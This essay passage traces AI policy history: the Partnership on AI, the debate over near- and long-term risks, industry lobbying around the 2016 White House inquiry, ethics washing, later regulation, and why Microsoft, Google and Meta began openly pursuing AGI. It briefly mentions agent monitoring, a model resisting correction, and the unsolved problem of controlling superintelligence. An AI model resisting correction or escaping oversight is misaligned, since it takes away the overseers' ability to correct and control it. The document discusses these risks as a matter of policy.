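The Partnership on AI celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2026, and its safety programme is now called "AI Safety". It uses that label broadly. In 2025 it applied it to posts about European rules for AI and responsible AI in Africa, and to a beginner's introduction to AI.

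The Partnership's most relevant recent work is on agents, which its founders left out when they talked about AI as a tool. A 2025 report gives a framework for deciding when an agent needs monitoring that detects failures as they happen. A newer report, which the Partnership summarises, finds that software for building agents does not consistently produce the records needed to monitor them. Without a record of what an agent did, its operators can hardly correct it. These reports are mainly for businesses that use agents, but they would be just as useful to someone worried about Bostrom's scenario.

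Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute, Russell's centre and South Korea's AI safety institute among its partners. It does not list Anthropic. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which all joined in 2017, are also absent, but the American Civil Liberties Union is listed.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

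The claim about the Partnership is based on an assumption that attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from the other. By 2023, people were mostly making the reverse accusation, that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from present risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies to an editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

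In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) had argued that it was a mistake to treat the two kinds of concern as separate. Today's research, policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, they wrote, and people working on current problems could learn from long-range forecasting. The Partnership fits the first part of this argument, since companies that have learned to report incidents or test for side effects have habits they will need later. It also shows the argument's limits, because working on court software doesn't teach people how to supervise a system that plans better than they do.

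Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to distinguish four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. An injustice caused by today's software could affect inequality for generations. The Partnership's SafeLife project used a simple agent to study a problem that gets worse as agents become more capable. Both are hard to classify as near-term or long-term, so counting the Partnership's "near-term" projects somewhat understates what it did for the long term.

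The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

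The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
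| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly different from zero once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed that standard, and it did not appear in the third and largest study. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the claim about the Partnership is the reverse, that present harms distracted from extinction. They also measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines. Someone answering a survey can worry more about both risks at once, but an organisation has to decide what its staff will work on, and the Partnership had enough staff for only a few projects at a time.

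*Bridging the gap* suggests that the two camps could avoid the choice by agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Independent testing before release is an obvious candidate. A civil rights group could support it because a model may discriminate, and Russell's centre because a model may resist correction.

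## Did the companies' messages hold off regulation?

In 2016 no government was close to requiring independent tests for AI in general, and the companies saw no need for such a rule. Google and several business groups told the White House that existing laws and agencies were enough to handle AI, and the White House largely agreed. But many others gave the White House similar advice, including some of the people most afraid of AI, so the companies' messages don't explain much of its position. European lawmakers were more willing to regulate and eventually passed a broad AI law.

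### The White House inquiry

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave people 25 days in the summer of 2016 to answer its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and would not consider replies of more than 2,000 words. It received 161 responses and released them on 6 September (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2016).

That number overstates how substantial the exercise was. In the collection the White House OSTP published, at least three respondents appear twice with the same text, and one entire reply is "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

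Google asked for "a cautious and nuanced regulatory approach". It wanted expert agencies to write any new safety rules that were needed for particular uses, and it expected "self-regulatory bodies" to play an important role. It also asked for research money, better public data and flexible copyright law. It thought many discussions of AI were speculative and dwelt on "theoretical edge cases". Its own near-term priorities were open research, work on tangible problems, and a more diverse field. Greg Corrado, one of the letter's two signers, joined the Partnership's board six months later. The Partnership could have been one of the self-regulatory bodies Google had in mind, but its founders said at the launch that it would not police anyone.

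X, the laboratory for ambitious projects at Google's parent company, wanted industries to have a chance to show that they could protect privacy and dignity "without early and prescriptive rules". It recommended following a recent process in which a government agency brought interested groups together to agree on voluntary privacy practices for drones. X also wanted regulators to hire more technical experts, who would have helped them both to write rules and to hold off on writing them.

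The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, more bluntly called "broad, overarching regulation" a mistake and said existing laws already covered AI's effects on privacy, security, safety and ethics. It also worried that misconceptions about AI made "reckless regulatory decisions" more likely. This is the clearest statement in the inquiry that AI's public image mattered for regulation, and it gave businesses a reason to correct that image.

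The Chamber and Google both described AI as a "practical software engineering tool" that was already helping millions of people, and wanted expert agencies to "take the lead". The shared wording suggests a common source, though it is unclear from the letters who wrote it first. Calling AI a tool supported the legal argument that the laws on cars, medical devices and discrimination already apply to whatever people do with it, so no law about AI as such is needed.

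To show that companies were behaving responsibly, the Chamber mentioned that firms like Google had set up AI ethics boards that "go beyond legal compliance". Google had promised such a board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but had not told the public who sat on it.

Some arguments for waiting were good. Toyota, which called regulation "premature", pointed out that about 35,200 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that human error causes most crashes. A rule that delayed safer cars by a few years could therefore lead to many avoidable deaths. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, added that many systems improve through use, so keeping them off the market might also slow work on safety.

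The American Action Forum, a think tank, proposed that before adopting any new rule, regulators should document actual harm to consumers, explain why current law cannot deal with it, and show that the rule's benefits exceed its costs. This test would work reasonably well for biased lending software, where investigators can collect cases and compare remedies. But it would rule out almost any measure against a catastrophe, because by the time anyone could document the harm, the rule would be too late to help.

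Technology companies liked to describe their products as augmenting people, but at least one of their allies objected to making augmentation a condition of public funding. In one reply, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed what it called alarmist myths about AI, complained that a federal research programme funded only robots designed to work beside people. It wanted the government to fund robots that could replace workers too, which it said had historically produced greater economic benefits.

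### The people who feared catastrophe did not ask for broad regulation either

Nate Soares of MIRI told the White House, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space". According to MIRI, he recommended this because experts were very uncertain about AI's future and the technology could soon save lives and solve social problems. He wanted the government to fund research on safety and control, and to encourage developers to cooperate rather than race each other.

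The Future of Life Institute replied similarly. It asked funders to put at least 5 percent of their AI spending into making systems safe, robust and understandable, and called for an international agreement against offensive autonomous weapons. It did not ask for a general AI law.

These organisations had no products to protect, so their advice is good evidence that a well-informed person could oppose regulation in 2016 for honest reasons. Legislators also could not have written specific safety requirements for a superintelligent machine, because nobody knew how to make one safe, so research had to come first on almost any view of the danger.

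Others wanted the government to do somewhat more. The AAAI, the society of AI researchers, opposed "blanket laws" but thought legislatures should pass some reasonable statutes, starting with a working group to draft model laws on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) urged the government to "act quickly" because institutions and skills take time to change. Columbus Research, a small company in San Diego, worried that someone experimenting with AI on rented computers might release a system that nobody could easily stop. Among other remedies, it suggested that certain kinds of AI developer should register with the government.

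### What the White House decided

The White House's conclusions appeared on 12 October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and invest in research on longer-term ones.

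This was a sensible argument for 2016, when safety research was cheap and there were no very capable systems to inspect. It no longer holds when some policies are worth adopting only if the fears are justified. A government that took loss of control seriously might, for example, want to know who was training the most powerful models and what tests they had run. The council did recommend watching for signs of progress towards general AI, which could have helped a later government recognise when such policies were needed.

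The council supported its timeline by citing "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away. But its footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. The council's reliance on private-sector experts is the best sign that the companies influenced the report, since they employed many of those experts. However, the AAAI, whose members included many academics, was just as sceptical about superintelligence.

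The council said officials should first ask whether existing rules covered a risk. If new requirements would raise costs or slow useful inventions, officials should look for ways to lower the burden without reducing safety. Google and the Chamber had asked for something close to this, but so had the AAAI, and MIRI called the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". The White House would probably have reached much the same conclusions even if the companies had not written.

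### Four positions in 2017

The European Parliament took the boldest position. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on robots. It wanted a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and an insurance scheme for damage that robots cause. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for the damage they did. In a model code attached to the resolution, Parliament asked designers to build in "kill switches".

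The Parliament also wanted robots to complement human abilities rather than replace them, and people to keep control of intelligent machines at all times. IBM had announced nearly the same principles a month earlier. IBM offered them as a reason to trust its products, but the Parliament wanted a law to secure them, so the idea of augmentation is not in itself an argument against regulation.

IBM gave the US Congress the opposite advice that June. In a letter to members, David Kenny opposed a robot tax and warned that the real disaster would be to hold the technology back.

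Elon Musk told the National Governors Association on 15 July that governments usually set up a regulatory agency years after bad things have happened and the public has protested. He thought AI was a rare case in which this would be too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Musk replied that an agency should first find out what was going on and then make rules.

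Musk and Ducey disagreed about the first part of the American Action Forum's test, whether government should wait for documented harm. Musk's argument was stronger if AI's worst harm would be irreversible, but his critics doubted that it would be. He also did not say what the rules should require, so even a governor who agreed with him would have had no bill to introduce. Bill Gates had said the year before that he had seen no concrete proposal.

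On 24 October the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, published its own AI principles. It urged governments to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede AI, and not to make companies hand over source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business. ITI's members accepted that autonomous systems must have safeguards that let people control them. This was more useful than IBM's prediction that AI would stay under human control, because engineers can build safeguards and outsiders can inspect them, although ITI did not arrange for anyone to do so.

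Microsoft's policy recommendation to governments, *Amplifying human ingenuity through artificial intelligence*, opens by calling the ways in which AI can "augment human capabilities" almost limitless, and cites an estimate that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. Eric Horvitz also testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2016 as a Microsoft research director. In his statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he mentioned that he was co-chair of the Partnership. The Partnership had said it did not intend to lobby, but senators were likely to keep his role in it in mind while he spoke for Microsoft.

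The companies also lobbied lawmakers directly. Google's parent company spent about $18 million on federal lobbying in 2017, more than any other company, though this covered all subjects, including tax and privacy.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics who suspected companies of publishing ethical principles to avoid binding rules soon called the practice "ethics washing", by analogy with the "greenwashing" of polluters.

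Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, made the charge in a 2018 essay called "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". He argued that governments and companies were turning to ethics as an easier option than law, and that companies could shop around for whichever principles suited them. His evidence was mostly the vagueness of the commitments themselves. He proposed six conditions that a serious ethical framework should meet:

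- It involves outsiders early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- It explains how and why it reaches decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It does not replace human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to the law, including what happens when the two conflict.

The Partnership on AI did well on the first condition, with human rights groups among its members and on its board. It failed the second because no independent party checked whether members followed its tenets. The tenets also include no guidance for when a member's commitments conflict with the law. By Wagner's standard, the Partnership was a poor substitute for regulation, though it was a respectable forum for discussion.

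Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in December 2019 that the lab's research fitted a Silicon Valley strategy to avoid enforceable restrictions. Ochigame drew on that experience and on internal messages. The article distinguishes three outcomes: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without hurting profits much, and regulation that restricts or bans a technology. Ochigame argued that companies could accept the first two and used the language of "ethical AI" to prevent the third. This helps to explain why the Partnership could agree on ten requirements for court software but not on a ban on any form of facial recognition. However, the account is one person's view of one laboratory, and the people it criticises may have believed in what they were doing.

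In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that many of the experts governments rely on for advice were not fully independent, though not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The comparison with tobacco is weaker for catastrophic risk than it may be for other harms. Cigarette makers hid what their own scientists knew about cancer, but Google researchers who worried about AI accidents published a paper about them in 2016.

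There was suggestive evidence in Europe too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on a group of 52 experts that the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines. He complained in 2019 that the group had far more people from industry than ethicists and had removed the words "red lines" from a list of uses that Europe should never allow.

In "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agreed with critics that companies misused the word "ethics" when they applied it to whatever they chose to do voluntarily. But she thought some critics were wrong to dismiss ethics altogether. She argued that people need moral argument to decide which laws are good and whether a technology should exist at all, and that a company's advertising does not make such argument worthless.

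Another reply is that voluntary principles can help lawmakers write binding rules later. The EU's AI Act refers to the guidelines that Metzinger criticised, and lawmakers borrowed some of their ideas. Officials who want to regulate explanations or human oversight benefit from earlier attempts to describe them. But the guidelines may also have given companies two or three extra years without binding rules, though nobody can tell how soon a law would have come without them.

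The critics have strong evidence that companies paid for much of the discussion and preferred the gentler conclusions, but much less evidence that any government dropped a particular law as a result.

### What was there to stop?

The companies' messages could only have held off regulation that someone might otherwise have passed. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the White House from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, lists the American proposals the centre feared. Nearly all of them came from academics. The table includes two of these proposals, along with measures that reached lawmakers.

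| Proposal | What it would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Robotics Commission (Ryan Calo, 2014) | Advise other parts of the US government on robots | It remained an academic proposal. |
| Artificial Intelligence Development Act (Matthew Scherer, 2016) | Set up an agency to certify AI as safe, with stricter liability for makers of uncertified systems | It remained an academic proposal. |
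| EU data protection regulation (adopted in 2016) | Restrict important decisions about people that software makes alone | It has applied since May 2018. |
| European Parliament's robot rules (2017) | Create a register, an agency and an insurance scheme | The Commission proposed neither the register nor the robot agency. |
| New York City's algorithm bill (2017) | Make city agencies publish the source code of certain automated systems | The council set up a task force instead. |
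| FUTURE of AI Act in the US Congress (December 2017) | Create a federal advisory committee on AI | Congress did not pass it. |

The only bill in the table that Congress considered would have created a committee. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2017, wanted fewer regulations of every kind. Steven Mnuchin, its treasury secretary, said that March that job losses to AI were "not even on our radar screen" and might be 50 to 100 years away, so officials who shared his view did not need reassurance from IBM.

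The New York bill is the best example of a rule that was scaled back, but the main objections to it were familiar lobbying arguments about security and companies' trade secrets, not augmentation. And the EU adopted its data protection law despite years of intense lobbying by technology companies.

The companies' messages may still have affected which ideas people took seriously. If lawmakers hear for years that AI is a practical tool and that fears of it come from films, they may never ask their staff to draft stronger rules. This kind of influence leaves little evidence, so nobody can rule it out. The messages would also have had to compete with warnings from Musk and Hawking, which got at least as much press.

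### Regulation since 2018

The companies soon stopped arguing that self-regulation was enough. Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018) devotes a section to developing policy and law for AI, and that July the company asked Congress to regulate facial recognition. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI was "too important not to" regulate. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which was close to what Google had wanted in 2016.

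These requests don't refute the charge of ethics washing, because Ochigame had predicted that companies would accept moderate rules. The details of the rules a company seeks matter more than its general support for regulation. A month after Altman's testimony, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. Still, Altman had publicly asked for government licensing, and a licence that the government can refuse is more than a technical adjustment.

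The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, made some of the companies' earlier assurances legal obligations. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must allow a person to oversee them, override their output and stop them. Providers must help the people overseeing these systems stay aware of automation bias. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice for doing so lists loss of control as one of them. European lawmakers had therefore accepted the subject of Bostrom's book as a matter for regulation ten years after it appeared.

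Enforcement has been slower. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 in most cases, and until August 2028 for AI built into products. Companies had complained about the cost and about unfinished technical standards. Critics saw the delay as a concession to lobbying, and both explanations may be right.

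In the United States, President Biden issued an order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration then asked the public what an AI plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses, over 60 times as many as in 2016. One stated aim of the plan was to prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies.

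That September the White House opened another inquiry, this time into existing regulations that might hinder AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) replied that laws that don't mention any particular technology already dealt with most of AI's harms. The Chamber of Commerce had said much the same nine years earlier, when AI systems were far less capable.

States have done more to regulate AI than Congress, which had not passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. California enacted a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Several of these companies had already promised to publish such frameworks, so the law made part of their self-regulation mandatory. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

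By 2025 the large companies were mostly arguing about who should regulate them and how strictly. In March, OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and OpenAI suggested that companies could work voluntarily with federal officials in return. In May, Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, two years after he asked them to create a licensing agency. In July, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed.

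## When and why did the companies start to speak openly of building AGI?

Microsoft began to speak openly of building AGI in 2019, when it paid for AGI research, and Google did so in 2023, when it named general AI as a company goal. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence", in which he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to have their own. In 2017 he had called it irresponsible to "drum up" doomsday scenarios about AI. IBM has not made a similar change in its public language.

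### Microsoft

In January 2018 Microsoft still talked about AI much as it had in 2016. Its president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum, introduced *The Future Computed* in a post that described a future "powered by a partnership between computers and humans". They listed six ethical principles and asked which jobs AI would eliminate and create. They expected that by 2038 digital assistants would manage people's schedules, prepare them for meetings and drive their cars. They did not mention AGI.

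On 22 July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would use Microsoft's computers to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence", which would "work with people" on problems such as climate change. But Microsoft mostly left it to OpenAI to talk about AGI. In the same press release, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history. Satya Nadella's quote is about democratising AI and keeping safety "front and center", and does not mention AGI.

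OpenAI (2019) set an unusually high standard for AGI. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Although such a system would be close to a superintelligence, he likened it to "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach".

Microsoft's product names were more modest. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a programming assistant called Copilot in 2021, and in March 2023 Microsoft gave the same name to an assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs. IT Brief UK quotes the explanation given at the launch, that people were "moving from autopilot to copilot". In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI* (Inskeep, 2023), Nadella gave a fuller reason, saying that Microsoft had designed the product so that "the human is in control" and that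 people should treat whatever it wrote as a first draft. That was good advice for a system that made things up, as Inskeep had found when Microsoft's search engine credited Nadella with a book of poems. But such mistakes become a weaker reason for keeping a human in control as they get rarer. Inskeep also asked about an AI that might think it could run Microsoft better than Nadella did. Nadella replied that Copilot was helping him write emails, and that he didn't worry about technology replacing him.

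In the same month that the office Copilot launched, Microsoft researchers, including Eric Horvitz, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Copilot. They thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

Microsoft did not announce a programme of its own until 6 November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman formed its superintelligence team. The delay was partly due to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which the two companies had just renegotiated. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the earlier terms had barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and had limited the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new team as an attempt to catch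 up in "an expensive and crowded race".

### Google

Building AGI was an old goal at Google, but in 2023 the whole company began to admit to it openly. On 20 April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) reminded his staff that when DeepMind started in 2010, many people thought general AI was "farfetched science fiction". He now expected AI, "and ultimately AGI", to drive one of the greatest transformations in history.

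Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that merging Alphabet's AI research teams into Google DeepMind would help to ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI" (Silicon Republic, *Alphabet creates new Google DeepMind unit by merging AI research teams*, 2023). In 2016, Eric Schmidt had told the public that fears of computers running amok belonged in films, and had praised AlphaGo in Fortune without naming the laboratory that made it.

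The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive work most people can, at over 50 percent before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. Legg's view has hardly changed since a 2011 interview on LessWrong, in which he gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

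### Facebook, now Meta

People at Facebook disagreed about the goal for years. Yann LeCun set up its research laboratory in 2013 "with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence", according to Fortune (2020). But Jerome Pesenti, who took charge of the company's AI work in 2018 and had earlier worked on Watson at IBM, hated the term AGI. In a May 2020 tweet reprinted by The Next Web, he called AGI "a meaningless concept" and complained that Elon Musk's talk of machines taking over was "distracting us from the real issues (eg fairness)".

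Pesenti left in 2022. On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg said in a video that the next generation of Meta's services "requires building full general intelligence", and brought the research laboratory closer to the group that made AI products. VentureBeat reported that he also promised to "open source it responsibly", which means letting other people download and change it.

By June 2025 Meta's goal was superintelligence, and Zuckerberg had a new laboratory with that word in its name. Meta adopted this goal despite the doubts of LeCun, its best-known researcher. Fortune (2025) pointed out that LeCun's laboratory had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and that he doubted language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. He preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence". In November he announced that he was leaving to start a company.

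In his July letter, Zuckerberg contradicted his 2016 argument that machines would overtake humans only if people programmed them to. He now reported "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source, a more cautious position than he had taken eighteen months earlier.

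Amazon, the other founder of the Partnership on AI, opened an "AGI" laboratory in San Francisco in December 2024.

### The statement on extinction

Between Google's announcement and Meta's, several people at these companies signed a warning their employers had played down for years. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

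The signatories from Google included Hassabis and Legg; Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer; and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Those from Microsoft included Horvitz, by then its chief scientific officer, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Bill Gates, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Suleyman, who was then running a start-up, also signed. The chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM did not. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Reuters he had asked many Meta employees to sign. LeCun replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet.

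Horvitz had dismissed the fear of losing control of AI in January 2015, but his signature is a smaller change than that suggests. Later that year he called the risk very small but asked for more study of it, and someone can consistently think that a small chance of extinction deserves priority. The statement gives no probability and doesn't describe how extinction might happen, so people who feared a runaway machine could sign it alongside people who feared terrorists using a chatbot. His signature does show that by 2023 a senior executive could say "extinction" in public without embarrassing the company, whereas in 2016 researchers at Google had preferred to write about accidents.

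### IBM

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, remains sceptical. At the end of 2025 he told The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that the known techniques had between a 0 and 1 percent chance of reaching AGI. He thought it would take something more, perhaps combining language models with established knowledge, and even to that he said only "maybe". But he expected today's AI to make businesses far more productive.

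Krishna also calculated the cost of the data centres that companies had announced. At roughly $80 billion per gigawatt, the total of about 100 gigawatts would cost $8 trillion, and he estimated that paying the interest alone would require about $800 billion of profit a year.

His estimate is more careful than the prediction IBM made in January 2017 that cognitive systems would not realistically attain independent agency, because it covers only known techniques. However, he gave it before the mathematical results of 2026. IBM's doubts also suit its commercial interests, as they did in 2016, since it mostly sells smaller models and advice to businesses and has no giant training programme to justify.

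| Company | 2016–2017 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nadella proposes rules for AI that assists humanity. | It funds AGI research in 2019 and forms a superintelligence team in 2025. |
| Google | Schmidt and Thrun write that AI thrives only in narrow, repetitive tasks. | Pichai names general AI as a goal in 2023. |
| Facebook (Meta) | Zuckerberg says that machines serve humans by default. | He adopts general intelligence as a goal in 2024 and superintelligence in 2025. |
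| IBM | Its principles rule out independent agency. | Krishna gives known techniques almost no chance of producing AGI. |

### Why they changed

Larger models gave the companies a technical reason to speak openly of building AGI. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI listed an advance for every year since 2012, including image recognition, machine translation, board games and finally writing. It credited them all to neural networks with more and more computing power. If the same approach kept working in such different fields, a general system might need more computing power rather than a new idea.

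Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on this in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of text. When they spent the computing power as efficiently as they could, the error followed a simple rule:

*error is proportional to (computing power)^(−0.05)*

Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent (a factor of 10^(−0.05)), and a thousand times cuts it by about 29 percent. These gains seem small for the money, but models also picked up abilities such as translation and programming as the error fell. The rule also let a company estimate how much a bigger computer would reduce the error before paying for it. But the rule only covers the prediction of text, so it justified the next round of spending better than it justified any particular date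 for AGI.

Microsoft's investment came before that paper, and fear of Google seems to have mattered more. The US government's antitrust case against Google made public an email that Scott sent Nadella and Gates in June 2019. In it, Scott admitted he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to build programs that played games. Then he looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training large language models and became "very, very worried". Nadella copied in the finance chief and replied that the email explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Less than three years earlier, Nadella had told customers that Microsoft was "not pursuing AI to beat humans at games".

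Competition also explains much of Google's timing. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest move "to keep from falling behind in the AI race", and Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster. ChatGPT had come out five months before. OpenAI had said in 2019 that building a product would mean "changing our focus", so it would license its technology instead, but it then built ChatGPT, which led other companies to reorganise. OpenAI's success probably also removed a commercial worry. IBM had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it might frighten customers, whereas OpenAI talked openly about AGI and attracted customers and investors.

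Zuckerberg openly gave recruitment as another motive. He told The Verge that it was important to convey the goal of general intelligence because many of the best researchers prefer "more ambitious problems". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, recalls that Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble", and interprets the announcement as an invitation to researchers who had taken that as Meta's view. He thinks Zuckerberg mentioned the 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips Meta was buying for the same reason, since researchers want to work where the chips are. Manila Bulletin's *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024) also reports that the goal was "largely to help attract the best engineers". Zuckerberg gave a product reason too, which was that a good assistant has to reason, plan, write code and remember, and he thought this required progress in every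 area of AI at once.

If the companies spoke of AGI partly to recruit, some of the change was in what they called their work. Goldman and Kahn wrote in November 2025 that companies were rebranding their advanced AI work as the pursuit of superintelligence, and that for now it was "better marketing than science". That was fair to say of laboratories that had changed their names faster than their research, but it looks less accurate now as a description of the technology, which by November 2026 had produced major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning.

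DeepMind's long-held aim of building general intelligence complicates all of these explanations. Hassabis had that aim in 2010 and LeCun wanted something like it in 2013, so Google and Facebook were both paying for the pursuit while their executives were reassuring the public. The best explanation for Google's change is that one laboratory's aim became useful to the whole company. Microsoft's change was more substantial, because it had no comparable laboratory and funded an outside one. Meta's was partly about products and partly about hiring. None of this required executives to change their minds about the danger, and there is little sign that such a change drove any of the announcements.

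### What is left of augmentation

The companies kept the language of augmentation and applied it to much more powerful machines. On Microsoft AI's website, Suleyman describes humanist superintelligence as AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it", which is nearly IBM's wording. According to eWeek's *Embrace AI as ‘Cognitive Amplifier’ Urges Microsoft CEO* (2026), Nadella called AI a "cognitive amplifier" in a post about the year ahead. He also recommended in the post thinking of AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute". In February 2026, Suleyman forecast that AI would soon automate most office tasks.

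In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg offered a choice between superintelligence as "a tool for personal empowerment" and as a force that replaces much of society. He accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". Meta, he said, would instead give people a superintelligence to use for their own goals. He promised that people would benefit from superintelligence and direct it, but he didn't explain why it would keep following their orders.

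Suleyman addressed that problem more directly than any executive had in 2016. In his essay for Microsoft AI, he asked how anyone could contain or align a system that "is – by design – intended to keep getting smarter than us". He wrote that people would have to do it "constantly, in perpetuity", with every laboratory and government taking part, and that nobody he had met, in the industry or outside it, had "a reassuring answer". In 2017, IBM had predicted that humans would stay in control, while Suleyman treated control as an unsolved problem and announced a superintelligence team in the same essay.

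Suleyman's proposed solution was to build systems that mostly stick to one domain and have limited autonomy, much as Eric Drexler had suggested in 2019. His main example was Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. He thought that doctors and patients would welcome "the extra support". The doctors in that comparison worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, so the gap would be smaller in a real hospital. Still, a system that only diagnoses seems easier to control than one that does everything.

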